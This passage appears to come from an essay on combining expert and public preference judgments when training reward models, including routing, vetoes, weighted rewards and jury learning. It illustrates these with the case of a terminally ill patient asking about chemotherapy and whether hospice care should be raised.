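A developer that wants both accuracy and representation can combine the pools in several ways. Suppose two responses describe a medicine's side effects. Response A is complete but hard to read, and response B is clear but leaves out a rare side effect. Of the doctors, 90% say A is more accurate, but 80% of the public would rather receive B.

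The cheapest option is to route each comparison to one pool. HelpSteer3 does this by subject, sending code to software engineers and science to people with degrees. The comparison about side effects would go to doctors, who would prefer A, unless someone classified it as a question of style and sent it to the public. Routing works well for a piece of code that either runs or doesn't, but badly for comparisons that mix facts and values.

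With a veto, experts first remove responses that are false or dangerous, and the public chooses among the rest. If the doctors consider the missing side effect serious, they remove B. Otherwise both responses remain, and the public chooses B. The veto prevents the public from choosing a dangerous response, however popular it is, but it gives a response no credit for being more accurate than the experts require.

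The number of experts needed to veto a response strongly affects how many responses are rejected. In HealthBench, physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If two physicians had judged every case, both would have marked the criterion as met in about 66% of cases and as not met in about 12%. Letting either physician veto a response would therefore reject about 34%, while requiring both would reject about 12%. A single-physician veto makes sense for lethal doses, where letting one bad answer through is much worse than losing several good ones. It makes less sense for minor omissions, and experts could also use it to block responses they dislike. Requiring a written reason for each veto, and allowing only listed grounds, would make this harder.

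The third option is to train one reward model on expert judgments of accuracy and another on the public's preferences, then add their scores:

total reward = expert reward + λ × public reward

Here λ is the weight on the public's score relative to the doctors'. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the doctors' choices give A a lead of 2.20, and the public's choices give B a lead of 1.39. A therefore wins if λ is below about 1.6, and B wins if it is higher. Unlike with routing, the developer can change λ later without collecting new data. MultiPref could be used for a similar experiment because, according to *ResponseRank*, its annotators gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

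The two rewards don't share a natural unit, so setting λ to 1 isn't neutral. More consistent annotators produce larger differences in reward, so at λ = 1 a careful expert pool would get more influence than a distracted one with the same opinions. Enough popularity can also outweigh a dangerous mistake when the rewards are added. A developer can prevent that by letting experts veto responses with the worst errors and using an exchange rate for smaller ones. To set the rate, it could show people pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other is easier to understand, and measure how much accuracy they would give up for easier reading.

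### Stating who is on the panel

All of these designs give some people more influence than others, often in ways that outsiders can't see. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) proposes making the choice of whom to give more influence explicit. The method trains a model to predict how each annotator would label an item. The designer then specifies a jury, for example one with more seats for women and Black people when the task is to detect online harassment. The model predicts the jurors' labels and combines them into a verdict.

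In a field evaluation, practitioners who used the method chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the classifications. The designer can compare different juries without recruiting anyone new. But the jurors never see the new item, and the predictions will be poor for groups with few annotators in the data. Someone who reads that patients held half the seats may believe that patients approved the answer, when a model only predicted that they would.

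Jury learning lets critics see whose judgments count and object to that choice, whereas a majority vote over whoever happened to do the work hides it. Publishing a jury's composition doesn't make it fair, though, because a company could openly give its own staff every seat.

### A dying patient's question

Suppose a patient tells a model that her lung cancer has spread. She asks whether another course of chemotherapy would help and how much of her morphine she can take for breathlessness. She doesn't mention hospice care, which aims for comfort near the end of life rather than a cure. The developer has to decide whether the model should raise it.

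| Step | Who has the power | How they could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Write the responses | The developer | Leave out any response that mentions hospice care |
| Sort the questions | Whoever the developer appoints | Call hospice a medical matter, so that clinicians decide |
| Check doses and prognosis | Clinicians | Use a veto to remove responses for other reasons |
| Choose the sample | The developer | Ask the general public instead of patients, or the reverse |
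| Judge whether to raise hospice | The sample | Vote for or against |
| Turn the votes into training data | The developer | Train on the majority's choice or keep the split |

The developer should start with at least three accurate responses. One explains hospice care, one answers only what the patient asked, and one asks whether she would like to hear about other kinds of care. Without the third, voters could choose only between telling every patient about hospice and telling only those who ask.

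The next step is to sort the questions, and the hospice question is the hardest to sort. The right dose of morphine and the patient's likely survival are factual matters, although nobody can know her survival precisely. Whether to raise hospice care depends partly on facts, such as whether it would relieve her breathlessness, and partly on how to balance her wish for information against the distress of hearing it unprepared. A clinician might say that offering hospice is simply good practice, while a patient group might say that patients should decide when to have that conversation. If the person sorting the questions agrees with the clinician, the question goes to experts and patients have no vote on it.

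A panel of patients, relatives and clinicians could do the sorting, in line with Bachmann and colleagues' proposal to set groups' weights democratically. The panel could also decide whether a chatbot should estimate survival at all, since Bachmann and colleagues think people should have a say in whether a system takes on a task.

The clinicians then check the doses and the prognosis. The patient hasn't said what treatment she has had, what dose she already takes or whether her kidneys work normally. The HealthBench results suggest that clinicians will disagree more without these details, so the developer should either add them to the prompt or favour responses that ask for them. The clinicians should remove a response that gives an unsafe dose or wrongly says that hospice patients can't have pain relief. They should not be able to remove a response just because they would have raised hospice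 themselves.

Next, the developer has to choose between patients and the general public. Suppose 60% of 400 members of the public want the model to raise hospice care, but only 45% of 400 patients with advanced cancer do. The majorities in the two groups disagree, and the gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Patients have the stronger claim because they have more at stake and don't have to imagine the situation. But they are harder to recruit, and many are too ill to judge long lists of responses. Bereaved relatives could help, though knowing how the illness ended may change their judgments.

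A jury would make the compromise between clinicians and patients visible, but someone would still have to decide how many seats each group gets. If 80% of clinicians and 45% of patients want hospice brought up, a jury of three clinicians and nine patients would on average be 54% in favour. Giving two of the clinicians' seats to patients would lower the figure to 48%, so whoever assigns the seats could change the majority, and may know that in advance.

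Standard training, the last step, could undo much of this care by turning a small majority into a model that almost always raises hospice care, or almost never does. Because opinion is so evenly divided, the developer would do better to train the model to ask the patient what she wants to discuss. Even that question isn't neutral, because mentioning "other kinds of care" may tell her something she wasn't ready to hear, so the developer should also ask patients to judge its wording. Clinicians should check that the finished model still gives safe doses when the conversation turns to hospice.
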